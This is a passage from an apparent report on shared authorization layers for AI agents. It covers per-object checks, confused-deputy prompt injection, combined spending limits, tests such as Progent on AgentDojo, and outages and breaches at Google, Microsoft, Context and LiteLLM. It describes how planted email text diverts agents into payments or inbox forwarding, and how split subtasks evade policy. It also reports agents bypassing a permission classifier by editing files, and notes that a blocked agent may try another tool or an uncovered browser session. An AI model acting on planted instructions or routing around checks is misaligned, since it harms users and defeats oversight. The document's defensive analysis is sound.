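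In another case, an employee asks an agent to delete a duplicate customer record, and the agent deletes the wrong one of the two. The shared layer permits the call because the agent is allowed to edit the whole table. If the application's database shows unpaid invoices for that customer, a rule in the application can refuse the deletion. If only the employee's intention distinguishes the two records, neither the shared layer nor the application has the information to stop the mistake. The practical protections are to show the employee the customer's name before the deletion or to keep deleted records recoverable for a while.

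Suppose a company requires a manager's approval before it pays any supplier more than $10,000 in a day, and an agent may make transfers of up to $500 on its own. In one day, the agent makes 24 transfers of $450 to one supplier, a total of $10,800. A check that examines each transfer separately permits all of them. A payment application that keeps a running total can stop this if every transfer goes through it. If the agent instead splits the transfers evenly among three applications, each records only $3,600, which is below the limit. A shared layer that adds the three totals can detect the breach.

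### Kinds of operation and particular objects

Rules about a kind of operation, such as "this agent may delete customer records", are easy to share because they require little more than a list of agents, tools and permissions, which looks much the same in every application. But a rule about one object, such as "this agent may delete record 4172 for this employee", depends on facts that can change during the day, like who owns a record, whether an invoice is unpaid, or whether the employee still looks after that customer.

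A shared layer can make decisions about specific objects if it has the relevant facts about them. The application can send those facts with each authorization request, or the layer can keep its own copy. Google's Zanzibar keeps its own copy, as Tallam (2026) explains in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. It stores relationships such as "owns" or "belongs to" between people and resources, and works out permissions from the resulting graph. Developers can also write a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs, as in AC4A, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe.

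With all of these methods, people who understand the application still have to send the right facts, keep the copy up to date or write a correct translation. Tallam notes that stored relationships go stale in ordinary operation, without any attack. If an employee moved to another team this morning and the copy still has her old role, even a correct rule will give the wrong answer.

Some calls do not identify the objects they affect. An agent might tell a database to delete the record of every customer who has not ordered since January. The shared layer can recognize a deletion, but only the database can work out which records it covers. Names cause a similar problem, because a file name can point to one file during the check and another when the tool acts. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that resolves the name to an object before deciding whether to allow the call, then confirms at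 the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

Checks on operations also fail when an agent can get the same effect by a different operation. Tallam cites a study that tested the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on deliberately ambiguous cases. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% bypassed the permission classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files.

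Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" to supply some of the missing knowledge. A contract would list the resources that a tool operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. A shared layer could then check these effects against its rules before the call runs. The layer would let harm through if a contract omitted an effect, and would block useful work if it listed effects the tool cannot have. Developers would also have to revise the contract whenever the tool's behavior changed. For example, a mail tool might start copying messages to an outside analytics service without any change to its name or arguments.

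Firms can share the program that evaluates access rules for individual objects, but much of the information it needs will still come from each application. Leaving these checks entirely to the applications is unsafe because many tool servers never check who is calling.

### The confused deputy

Even accurate facts about the object may not show whom the agent is acting for. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and misuses it for another because it cannot determine which authority a request should carry. Surapani and colleagues describe how this happens with agents. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service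 carries out the transfer. The service has identified its caller correctly but has no information that an outsider's email prompted the request.

The model receives the user's request and the email's contents as text in the same context, with no dependable boundary between instructions and data. If it follows instructions planted in the email, its tool calls carry the user's valid authority, so the attacker needs no password. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment, not on how cleverly the attacker writes. The calendar assistant described earlier could do no harm because it had permission only to read one week of appointments. An agent with permission to pay invoices could send money to the attacker, and the same kind of check would allow the payment.

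Better identification of users and agents does not solve this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday work while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. The gateway's identity checks could not distinguish the user's request from the planted one, because both arrived under the same identity. However, a list of known payees did block the attacker's transfers.

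Surapani and colleagues suggest removing an agent's permission to write or send after it has read outside content, until someone authorizes it again. Another remedy is to give each component a reference that identifies one object and grants authority to act on it. A finance agent that holds only a reference to one approved invoice has no general power to pay, so planted text can't make it pay a different one. Neither remedy is easy to apply at a shared gateway. Removing write permission requires a record of what the agent has read, which the agent's own framework would have to supply. Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforced references through an entire chain of agents.

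Narrow permissions do not prevent every attack. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks each tool call against rules, excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, a seller could plant text in a product description that persuades a shopping agent to choose that product over other suitable ones. Every call would follow the rules because the user authorized this kind of purchase.

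### Agents that use a browser

An agent that clicks through a website in an employee's logged-in session bypasses checks on tool calls. The website still applies its own rules for the employee, but it has no record of the narrower permissions she gave the agent. If she may delete customer records but the agent may only read them, the website will still accept the agent's click on "delete".

Developers can move the check to the browser's network traffic. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, ceLLMate. A map translates a website's network requests into meaningful actions, and a browser extension blocks outgoing requests that the rules do not allow. In its tests, ceLLMate blocked all 12 simulated injection attacks and added 7% to 15% to the running time. But someone has to write the map and keep it current, so the check again depends on knowledge of the particular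 site.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the internet standards body IETF, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can recognize the company that runs the agent. As South explains, this establishes that a responsible platform sent the request, but not which actions the user allowed.

### Limits on combined actions

The argument for a shared layer is strongest when individually harmless actions do harm together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorized to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy two if its first request times out, the purchase goes through anyway, and the agent tries again.

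Preventing this requires a shared record of the limit. Before each purchase, an agent has to reserve part of what remains, and the check and reservation have to happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both claim the last item. Each purchase also needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so that the seller can recognize a repeat. This is standard practice for ordinary software, which retries by sending the same request again. But an agent may react to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it or trying another tool, and the old identifier then no longer matches.

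To enforce a combined limit, firms have to share a running service, or at least a common record that every application updates before it acts. If two applications use identical rules and code but keep separate totals, each will permit the full amount.

A company can sometimes manage without a shared layer. If all payments leave from one bank account, the bank can cap the day's total. If one agent makes every call, the program that coordinates its steps can count them. The company needs a shared layer when several agents act through several applications and no later system handles all of their actions.

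Few systems use this advantage fully. Uchibeke's paper presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification that gives each agent a signed credential listing its permissions and limits. The sample credential caps payments at $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. But Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version evaluates each call independently, so a series of small transfers could exceed a combined limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals for each agent, which could catch one agent that makes 24 small transfers but not two agents that make 12 each.

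Limits on combined information are even less developed. Surapani and colleagues reviewed work up to mid-2026 and compared ten families of security mechanisms with seven requirements. Limiting what an agent may do with combined information was the only requirement that no family met more than partially; two met it partially and eight did not meet it at all. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, emails and contacts might infer a personal relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Payments can simply be added up, but there is no similar way to calculate how much two harmless documents reveal together.

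Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that this problem can arise without an attacker. One agent retrieves a dataset, a second retrieves another, and a third combines them for a user who has no right to the combined result. Attackers can also exploit this weakness. Tallam cites a study in which attackers split a request into subtasks that each looked harmless but together broke company policy. They succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

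Some systems offer a partial defense. PCAS, another system that Tallam describes, keeps a graph of which messages, calls and results led to which others, and applies rules to the graph instead of to single calls. With PCAS, compliance with policy rose from 48% to 93% across several leading models. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system tested in *Bounded Agents* (2026) records an agent's session history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The paper's analysis of results on AgentDojo traces four cases, or 22%, to a pair of actions missing from the rules. Such omissions are hard to avoid, because 50 tools make 1,225 possible pairs and far more sequences of three or four.

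A shared layer can enforce limits on an agent's combined activity across applications, which separate applications cannot do, but someone has to specify those limits first. It also has no record of what happens inside the model after the agent reads two permitted documents.

### Experiments on checks before tool calls

Several groups have measured how well rule-based checks stop harmful calls. Shi and colleagues ran the most informative test, on a system called Progent. A language model first writes rules for the user's task, and a separate program checks every tool call against them. By default, the program blocks calls that match no rule.

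In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to that one recipient. One of the emails the agent then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The rules don't allow the agent to send email, so the check blocks the call.

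Planted text could also trick the model into proposing a rule that permits the theft. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the rules needs approval only if it would allow a call that the old rules blocked. The approval can come from a person or from a setting the user chose in advance. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

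The table compares Progent's results with those of two other systems. ASB is a second benchmark of attacks on agents.

| Test | Attack success without strict rules | Attack success with them | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Completion maintained |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion maintained |
| Uchibeke, public contest | 74.6% | 0% | Not measured |
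| *aiAuthZ*, AgentDojo banking tasks | 0% | 0% | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, and had the system accept every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee only holds back updates that nobody has approved, so it did not produce these results. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which the model wrote before reading any outside content. These rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

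Progent lets a company set fixed rules that apply to every task and override the rules for a single task. In the AgentDojo test, these fixed rules allowed harmless read-only tools and forbade nothing. The test is therefore good evidence for rules that fit the task, which a shared layer could enforce, but little evidence that one set of company-wide rules would work as well.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. On the easiest level, where the rules allowed almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. On the hardest level, none of 879 did. But Uchibeke describes the rules on that level as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". If they forbade every transfer, an attacker could succeed only by getting around the check itself, so the result would be evidence that nobody did so, but not that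 the rules could separate good transfers from bad ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke says that this level allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which would make the result more impressive. The paper doesn't include a count of legitimate transfers that went through, so readers cannot tell how useful the agent remained. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

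The *aiAuthZ* test had the opposite difficulty, because two current models already resisted the attack without a gateway. Each condition had 20 pairings of a user's task with an attack. The gateway blocked seven calls that the models made toward the attacker, but it could not lower an attack success rate that was already zero. It also blocked a legitimate first payment because the payee was not on its list of known payees, which accounts for the fall in completed tasks. One blocked payment has a large effect on the percentage in so small a test, but the trade-off is real because a strict list blocks new suppliers as well as thieves.

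Newer models may resist a benchmark's standard attacks and still fail against better ones, so testers need a way to measure the check separately from the model. *Bounded Agents* does this by inserting the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The test covered 609 task-attack pairs. Even with no defense, some attacks failed because the agent had not yet retrieved the data they were meant to steal.

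The delay from checking simple rules appears manageable. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the provider's servers, excluding network time. At that rate, an agent that made 200 calls in sequence would wait about 11 seconds in total for decisions, while each tool typically takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run. Checks on the user's own machine took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because they had to start a separate Python process. Surapani and colleagues expect checks that also examine the task, the delegation chain and the origin of each argument to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

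None of these measures includes what happens to the user after a correct refusal. Bhatia and Neuman explore this with a worked example, not an experiment. A user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment and allows it to send the required documents and pay a holding deposit, which the user will lose if the application fails. The assistant pays, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the excessive request and stops the process. A benchmark would count this as a success, but the user has lost the deposit and the apartment. A person could have negotiated, or decided the documents were worth handing over.

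Bhatia and Neuman propose that when stopping would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first tell the user what it has completed, what it can undo and what the user stands to lose. A shared decision point could offer the user such a choice only if the application sent it information about the deposit and the conditions for losing it. For reversible steps, Bhatia and Neuman would put the remedy, such as an instruction to release a held payment, into the token so that another company's agent could carry it out. They also suspect that easy recovery would tempt developers to check less carefully, though nobody has measured this for agents.

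## Outages and break-ins at a shared layer

Besides lacking information about a task, a shared layer can suffer an outage or a break-in. During an outage, every application that depends on the layer stops getting "permit" or "deny" answers at the same time, and people notice within minutes. In a break-in, an intruder gains the layer's powers and can reach anything it controls. The intruder may target only a few customers and go unnoticed for weeks. The break-in also doesn't end when the operator fixes the vulnerability, because the intruder keeps any secrets they copied.

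### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through Service Control, a shared program that checks that each request is authorized and within the customer's policy and quota. On June 12, 2025, Service Control crashed worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the web checkout company Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

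Google had added a new quota check to the program on May 29. Engineers released the code one region at a time, a standard precaution, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody had made yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered Google's database, which copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to read the missing data, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

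The gradual release protected Google against code that fails as soon as it runs, but not against bad data that reaches every region at once. The outage involved four of the six things that applications can share. A faulty rule triggered a bug in common code, and one operator's systems delivered that rule to every copy of the running service.

Google's engineers started work on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had a built-in off switch, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's preliminary figures, which were slightly longer, at three hours overall and about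 two hours for every region except us-central1.

Google's report does not give the number of customers affected. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar among the products that had trouble, along with outside services such as Spotify and parts of Cloudflare. Ventrata warned that some orders and payments might not be going through. About four hours after the crash began, it declared its services fully recovered. Google's public status page ran on the systems that had failed, so the first official notice came about an hour late. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with their other services.

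The off switch limited the harm, and so did the fact that not all work needed Service Control. According to BTW Media, Google reported no direct effect on existing streaming and infrastructure resources. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, describes an authorization failure in which Google had difficulty determining what users and services were allowed to do, even when it had authenticated them. A machine that is already running can often continue without new permission, but an agent that needs a new decision for every tool call cannot. A similar crash in an agent authorization layer would therefore interrupt work in progress as well as new work.

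### Smaller outages in 2026

Google had another failure on August 20, 2026, when many services in its Oregon region, including identity and access management, slowed down or returned errors. It lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026), close to the length of the June 2025 failure, but it centered on one region.

Companies that run their own gateways have outages too, but each one usually affects a single company. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that puts models from many providers behind one interface and controls agents' access to MCP tools. In April 2026, some customers' LiteLLM gateways briefly lost contact with their databases and froze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. The software that supervises running programs treated the frozen gateways as dead and killed them. A short database fault therefore became a full outage, which the reconnection code was meant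 to prevent.

Those customers shared code but not a running service, so one customer's database trouble did not stop another's agents. A bug in September had an even narrower effect. Everyone on version 1.100.0 had it, but it caused trouble only when a model provider kept failing and the gateway could not reach a cache at the same time. LiteLLM reports that this happened to one enterprise customer, whose gateways ran out of memory dozens of times over about two days, and thousands of requests failed.

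For about three hours in February, the gateway wrongly refused requests for a newly added Anthropic model from users whose rules allowed every Anthropic model. The software had updated its main list of models but not the separate list it used to interpret those rules. Users received a message that their key was not allowed to access the model. A person who compared the refusal with the rule might suspect a fault, but an agent would have good reason to treat the refusal as real. The AuthZEN interface distinguishes "the rules forbid this" from "there is no answer", but that does not help when the software misapplies the rules.

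### Failing closed and failing open

When the authorization service doesn't respond, the enforcement point has to either block the call or let it through. In June 2025, Google's checker, Service Control, crashed and blocked requests. Google then promised to rebuild it as separate modules that fail open, so that requests could still pass if one check broke.

That makes sense for quotas. If a quota check fails open for three hours, some customers use more than their allowance and Google can bill them later, whereas a permission check that fails open may let a stranger read or delete someone's data. It's unclear from Google's report whether the promise extends to permissions, but the report shows why an operator would want to separate the two, because a fault in a quota check had taken down the program that also handled authorization.

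LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release notes describe a setting that lets an administrator choose in advance what happens when a guardrail, a check on the content of requests and replies, breaks. The gateway can record the failure and continue with the request instead of returning an error. LiteLLM recommends this for checks that are not critical. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which checks are critical, and the same check may be critical for one tool and unimportant for another.

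An attacker who can overload the decision point can switch off the rules if the layer fails open, or stop every agent in the company if it fails closed. Failing open also undoes any revocation recorded only at the decision point. If an administrator withdrew an agent's permissions last week, applications that fail open will accept that agent's calls again during an outage.

### Agents stopped halfway through a task

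Blocking a task is simplest before it starts. Conventional web requests may take half a second, so an outage interrupts few of them, but agents' tasks last longer. If a company starts 600 agent tasks an hour and each takes 20 minutes, about 200 are in progress at any moment, and a layer that fails closed will stop all 200 at whatever step they have reached.

In a conventional program, programmers can plan for interruptions by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. They can't do this for steps that an agent chooses as it goes, often across tools with no common way to undo changes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as working in a continuous loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving. An agent that receives an error from the enforcement point therefore takes it into account when planning its next step.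 The agent may wait, which is usually best, but it may also try a different tool or open a browser session that the layer doesn't cover.

Agents that keep retrying during an outage can also slow recovery. Suppose a decision point normally handles 500 requests a second, and 10,000 agents each retry once a second until it returns. It would restart under 20 times its usual load and might well crash again. Google had this problem with its own software in us-central1 and found that the software lacked a precaution against it, randomized waits that grow longer after each failed attempt.

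The right choice between blocking and allowing depends on the action, as three examples show. In each, the layer is down for two hours.

Suppose the office assistant tries to look up an employee's appointments during a two-hour outage of the decision point. If the enforcement point blocks the read, she opens the calendar herself and loses a few minutes. If it allows every read, the assistant will probably do nothing wrong, but any other agent that can reach the calendar tool could read anyone's appointments, and nobody can undo that disclosure. A compromise is to allow only the kinds of read that the decision point permitted the assistant that morning. The employee may have withdrawn her permission since then, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing earlier answers, but the risk is probably acceptable for two hours of access to her own appointments.

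**Paying an invoice.** A finance agent is about to pay $8,000, and the supplier charges a $160 fee for late payment. If p is the chance that an unchecked payment is fraudulent or mistaken, and the company cannot recover a bad payment, allowing it is cheaper on average only when

p × $8,000 < $160

so p must be below 2%. The company's ordinary rate of bad payments may be well below that. But an attacker who causes the outage, or simply notices it, will send fraudulent requests while the check is down, so the ordinary rate is a poor guide. Limits on combined payments would also stop working if the layer kept the running total. Payments should therefore fail closed.

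That rule needs an exception for payments already under way. Suppose the agent has sent the money and the layer fails before the agent can mark the invoice as paid. Blocking that update leaves the invoice on the unpaid list, and another agent may pay it again after the outage. It is safer to get permission for both steps before any money moves, or to let the update through. Either solution requires the finance application to signal to the enforcement point that the payment and the update belong together.

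Suppose an agent supervising a packaging line sees that a box has jammed. If its stop command needs a permit from the shared authorization layer and none comes, failing closed blocks the protective action and leaves the machine running. The stop command should therefore work without the shared layer, but the restart command should fail closed, because someone may be reaching into the machine to clear the jam.

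Allowing stop commands also creates a risk, since an intruder could halt production repeatedly. The machine can reduce this risk by accepting stop commands only from agents that it can authenticate itself. Some equipment, such as a cooling pump, is also dangerous to stop. A general rule in a shared layer cannot determine which state is safe for each machine, so engineers who know the equipment have to decide that beforehand and build it into the machine's own controls.

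### A stolen signing key

The best-documented break-in at a shared identity service took place in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, found that an espionage group linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

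The intruders had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer mail, but some of Microsoft's software did not properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys. The intruders could therefore forge tokens that gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The signing key, the code that checked tokens, and the operator responsible for both were all shared, and all three failed.

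The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, and the next day a rule it had built on a detailed access log set off several alerts. Only customers who paid for a premium service could see that log, so other victims had less chance of noticing anything. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, nine days after the discovery. Almost at once, the group began trying to get back in by phishing, which suggests the measure had worked.

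The State Department's monitoring and the intruders' own choice of targets limited the harm. Nothing in the design would have kept the intruders to 22 organizations, so the number of victims is a poor measure of the harm possible with the key. An intruder who wanted to cause disruption instead of reading diplomats' mail might have chosen very different targets.

Microsoft had planned to retire the signing key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Staff replaced old keys in its consumer system by hand, and in 2021 the company stopped replacing them entirely because the process had contributed to a major cloud outage. The old key therefore stayed in use partly because Microsoft was trying to avoid another outage. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked,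 so some of the blame belongs to Microsoft rather than to shared identity services in general.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

### Stolen tokens at an AI office suite

In March 2026, an intruder broke into Context, an AI company whose office suite let agents prepare documents and take actions in users' other applications. Context held access tokens so that the agents could act for users. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the intruder entered its cloud environment and probably took tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The intruder then appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications.

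Vercel was not a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let that grant take effect across its business systems. The shared component that failed was a store of credentials, but the harm depended on how much each credential allowed. The intruder would have gained far less from a token that could only read one folder.

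Context detected the intrusion in March, hired outside investigators and told one customer it had identified as affected. Only in April did Context learn, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that tokens had probably been stolen. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that his company had contacted Context to help establish the full scale of the incident. In its statement, Context doesn't say how many users lost tokens or how long the intruder had access.

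Context shut down the whole consumer product, which closed the token store but could not retrieve copies of tokens that had already left it. Context says its business customers were unaffected because their version runs in their own environments, separately from the consumer product.

Trend Micro, a security company, points out that the incident also exposed Vercel's customers, who had no direct relationship with Context. Those customers could not have reduced the risk by examining their own suppliers, because Context was not one of them.

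### Malicious updates to a common gateway

On March 24, 2026, intruders published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway, which were available for about 40 minutes before the public package index quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the compromise began with a security scanner it used when building its software. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organizations, although researchers' estimates vary considerably.

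The attack in October is better documented. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a key for one of the company's own agent platforms, an experimental system in which agents proposed changes to code. Staff accidentally published the key on May 27, quickly noticed the mistake and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. An intruder used it 136 days later, on October 10.

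The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but the platform held a credential with owner-level access to all of the company's code, so a mistake in an experimental project gave the intruder control of the main product. On October 21, the intruder published a malicious version of the gateway through LiteLLM's official release process. The release had a valid signature, so a customer who checked it before installing would have found nothing wrong.

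The malicious release went out at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. The Python package was unavailable by 13:23 and the ready-to-run images by 14:20, so users could install the package for up to about 1 hour 43 minutes and the images for up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to infected images during that time. A company that automatically installed whatever carried those labels had in effect let LiteLLM's release process decide which code its gateway ran.

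LiteLLM says that the malware did not affect customers on its private enterprise release or anyone who stayed on an earlier version. For affected users, the harm outlasted the short exposure because the malware copied credentials from the whole machine, and they had to replace all of them.

As at Microsoft, an effort to keep the service working had weakened a control. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers approve a release, so it could publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang caution that the rule might not have stopped the attack, since an intruder with an owner's powers could have removed it.

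### One gateway with everyone's permissions

The October malware also searched the gateway's database for the keys that give access to model providers. Cornelißen observes that companies keep their AI systems' most valuable keys there. This follows from the design, because the gateway must hold the keys itself to spare each application from holding them.

The same is true of an MCP server that connects agents to many tools. Suppose one server handles mail, customer records and payments for 200 employees and stores a separate credential for each person and tool, 600 in all. An agent working for one employee can use at most three of these credentials, while anyone who controls the server can use all of them. Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't reduce this number, because permissions limit what the server will do for agents, not what an intruder can do with it. If the server instead uses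 one powerful credential for each tool, the intruder needs only three secrets, and the tools' records won't show which employee's data the server was supposed to be using.

Companies are putting more functions into such gateways. LiteLLM advertises a single control plane for agents, models and MCP tools that keeps access, credentials, spending and audit records tied to the right caller. This would address shared keys and unclear records, but an intruder who broke into the control plane would get the credentials, the access rules and the audit records together.

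The code that checks credentials can itself be vulnerable. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed a vulnerability in the part of its gateway that verifies callers' keys. Logs can also expose credentials. In March, the company found that when certain custom checks returned the full details of a request, the gateway could copy callers' keys into its logs in readable form, where administrators and people with access to monitoring systems could see them. Central records make it easier to investigate an agent's actions, but any that contain credentials need the same protection as the credential store.

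### Which shared parts failed

| Case | What failed | Reported reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A rule, common code, a running service and its operator | Google customers worldwide | About 2 hours in most regions, up to 3 in one |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key, common code and the operator | 22 organizations and more than 500 people | At least six weeks |
| Context, March 2026 | Stored credentials | Some consumer users, and Vercel | Not stated |
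| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The maker's credentials, then common code | Possibly more than 2,500 organizations | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The maker's credentials, then common code | Users who installed the release | 1 hour 43 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |

The durations for LiteLLM measure how long the malicious versions were available, not how long the stolen credentials remained useful. All four break-ins involved stolen credentials, but the outage did not. A company that uses a shared layer's rules and decisions but keeps its credentials elsewhere would therefore avoid much of the harm in these break-ins but still face the outage. No published standard failed in any of these cases. Microsoft's service used a common login standard, but the error was in software that Microsoft had not adequately updated.

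### Separate systems also fail

These incidents are known because they were large or because an operator published an account of them. They can't show how often shared layers fail, or whether a company would have had fewer failures with 40 separate checks. The intruders mostly took email and credentials, so the cases also provide little evidence about how much harm someone could do by using a compromised layer to direct customers' agents.

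Separate systems attract much less attention when they fail. No review board investigates a case like the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open to anyone. Otsuka and colleagues also report that many organizations run their agents on shared keys, so separate checks don't guarantee separate credentials.

Public records leave out some failures of shared services too. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud providers do not always disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. Customers may therefore never learn how often their provider was vulnerable, which leaves them little basis for comparing it with an in-house system.

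The stronger argument for a shared service is that its operator can repair it for everyone. Microsoft invalidated one key and apparently ended the intruders' access at all 22 organizations. When LiteLLM found that attackers could bypass authentication in some configurations of its gateway, it updated every customer on its hosted service before publishing the flaw. Companies that ran their own copies had to install a corrected version themselves, and those that delayed were still exposed after the details became public.

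That delay is becoming more dangerous because, LiteLLM warns, AI agents can help attackers turn a published fix into a working attack before users can upgrade. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for the most severe flaws privately at first. This helps organizations that install them promptly, but each still has to do its own upgrade, while customers of the hosted service do not.

Central repair begins only when the operator knows something is wrong. Microsoft learned of its intruders from the State Department, and Context learned of its probable token theft with Vercel's help. The repair can also be much slower than the failure. Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds, but switching off the code it triggered took 40 minutes. At LiteLLM, the infected images stayed available almost an hour longer than the Python package because colleagues first had to wake the people with access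 to the image registry.

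## The same mistake in every application, and how to weigh it

Spare copies give little protection against a common-cause failure, since whatever breaks one copy breaks the others. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that checks may also fail together if they share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption, so having many checks gives little assurance by itself.

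A wrong rule in a shared authorization layer is a common-cause failure, like an outage or a break-in, even when the layer applies the rule correctly everywhere. Suppose a company lets agents pay suppliers up to $1,000 without approval, and someone types $10,000 into the shared rule. The decision point responds promptly, every credential is valid, and there is no intruder. When an agent pays $8,000 to the wrong supplier, the log records a permitted payment. An auditor who compares the log with the rule will find nothing wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with what the finance director wanted.

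Remedies for other failures don't correct a wrong limit. A backup server keeps decisions available during an outage, but it applies the same $10,000 limit. New signing keys lock out an intruder but leave the limit unchanged. Once somebody notices the mistake, a single edit corrects it for every application, though staff still have to follow up on each bad payment separately.

Separate checks can also contain the same mistake. If the finance department circulates a memo with the wrong limit, 40 teams may each program that limit into their own check, and the company will need 40 corrections. The safety a company gains from separate checks therefore depends on how independent their causes of failure are.

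### A model with 100 applications

The numbers in this model are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A company has 100 applications, each with its own authorization check. Each check has a 10% chance of a harmful failure in any year, independently of the others, so the company should expect 100 × 0.10 = 10 application failures a year. A shared layer would have a better team and only a 2% chance of failing, but a failure would affect all 100 applications, so the company should expect 100 × 0.02 = 2 application failures a year. By this count, the shared layer is five times safer.

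For many kinds of harm, 100 failures on the same day are worse than one failure a year for a century, even though the expected number of failures is the same. If ten of a company's 100 applications fail, employees can use the other 90, and the company's few security specialists can deal with the ten. If all 100 fail together, employees have nothing to switch to and the specialists have to choose what to save.

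A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of N, the number of applications that fail together. One failure then scores 1, ten score 100, and a hundred score 10,000. For the separate checks, N averages 10 but varies from year to year, with a variance of 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

separate checks: 10² + 9 = 109

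shared layer: 0.02 × 100² = 200

The ranking has reversed, although the shared layer still causes only a fifth as many failures. It breaks even when its yearly chance of failure, q, satisfies q × 10,000 = 109, or q = 1.09%. To be worth adopting on this measure, it must fail no more than about one-ninth as often as each check it replaces.

For n applications whose separate checks each fail with probability p, the break-even point is

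q = p² + p(1 − p)/n

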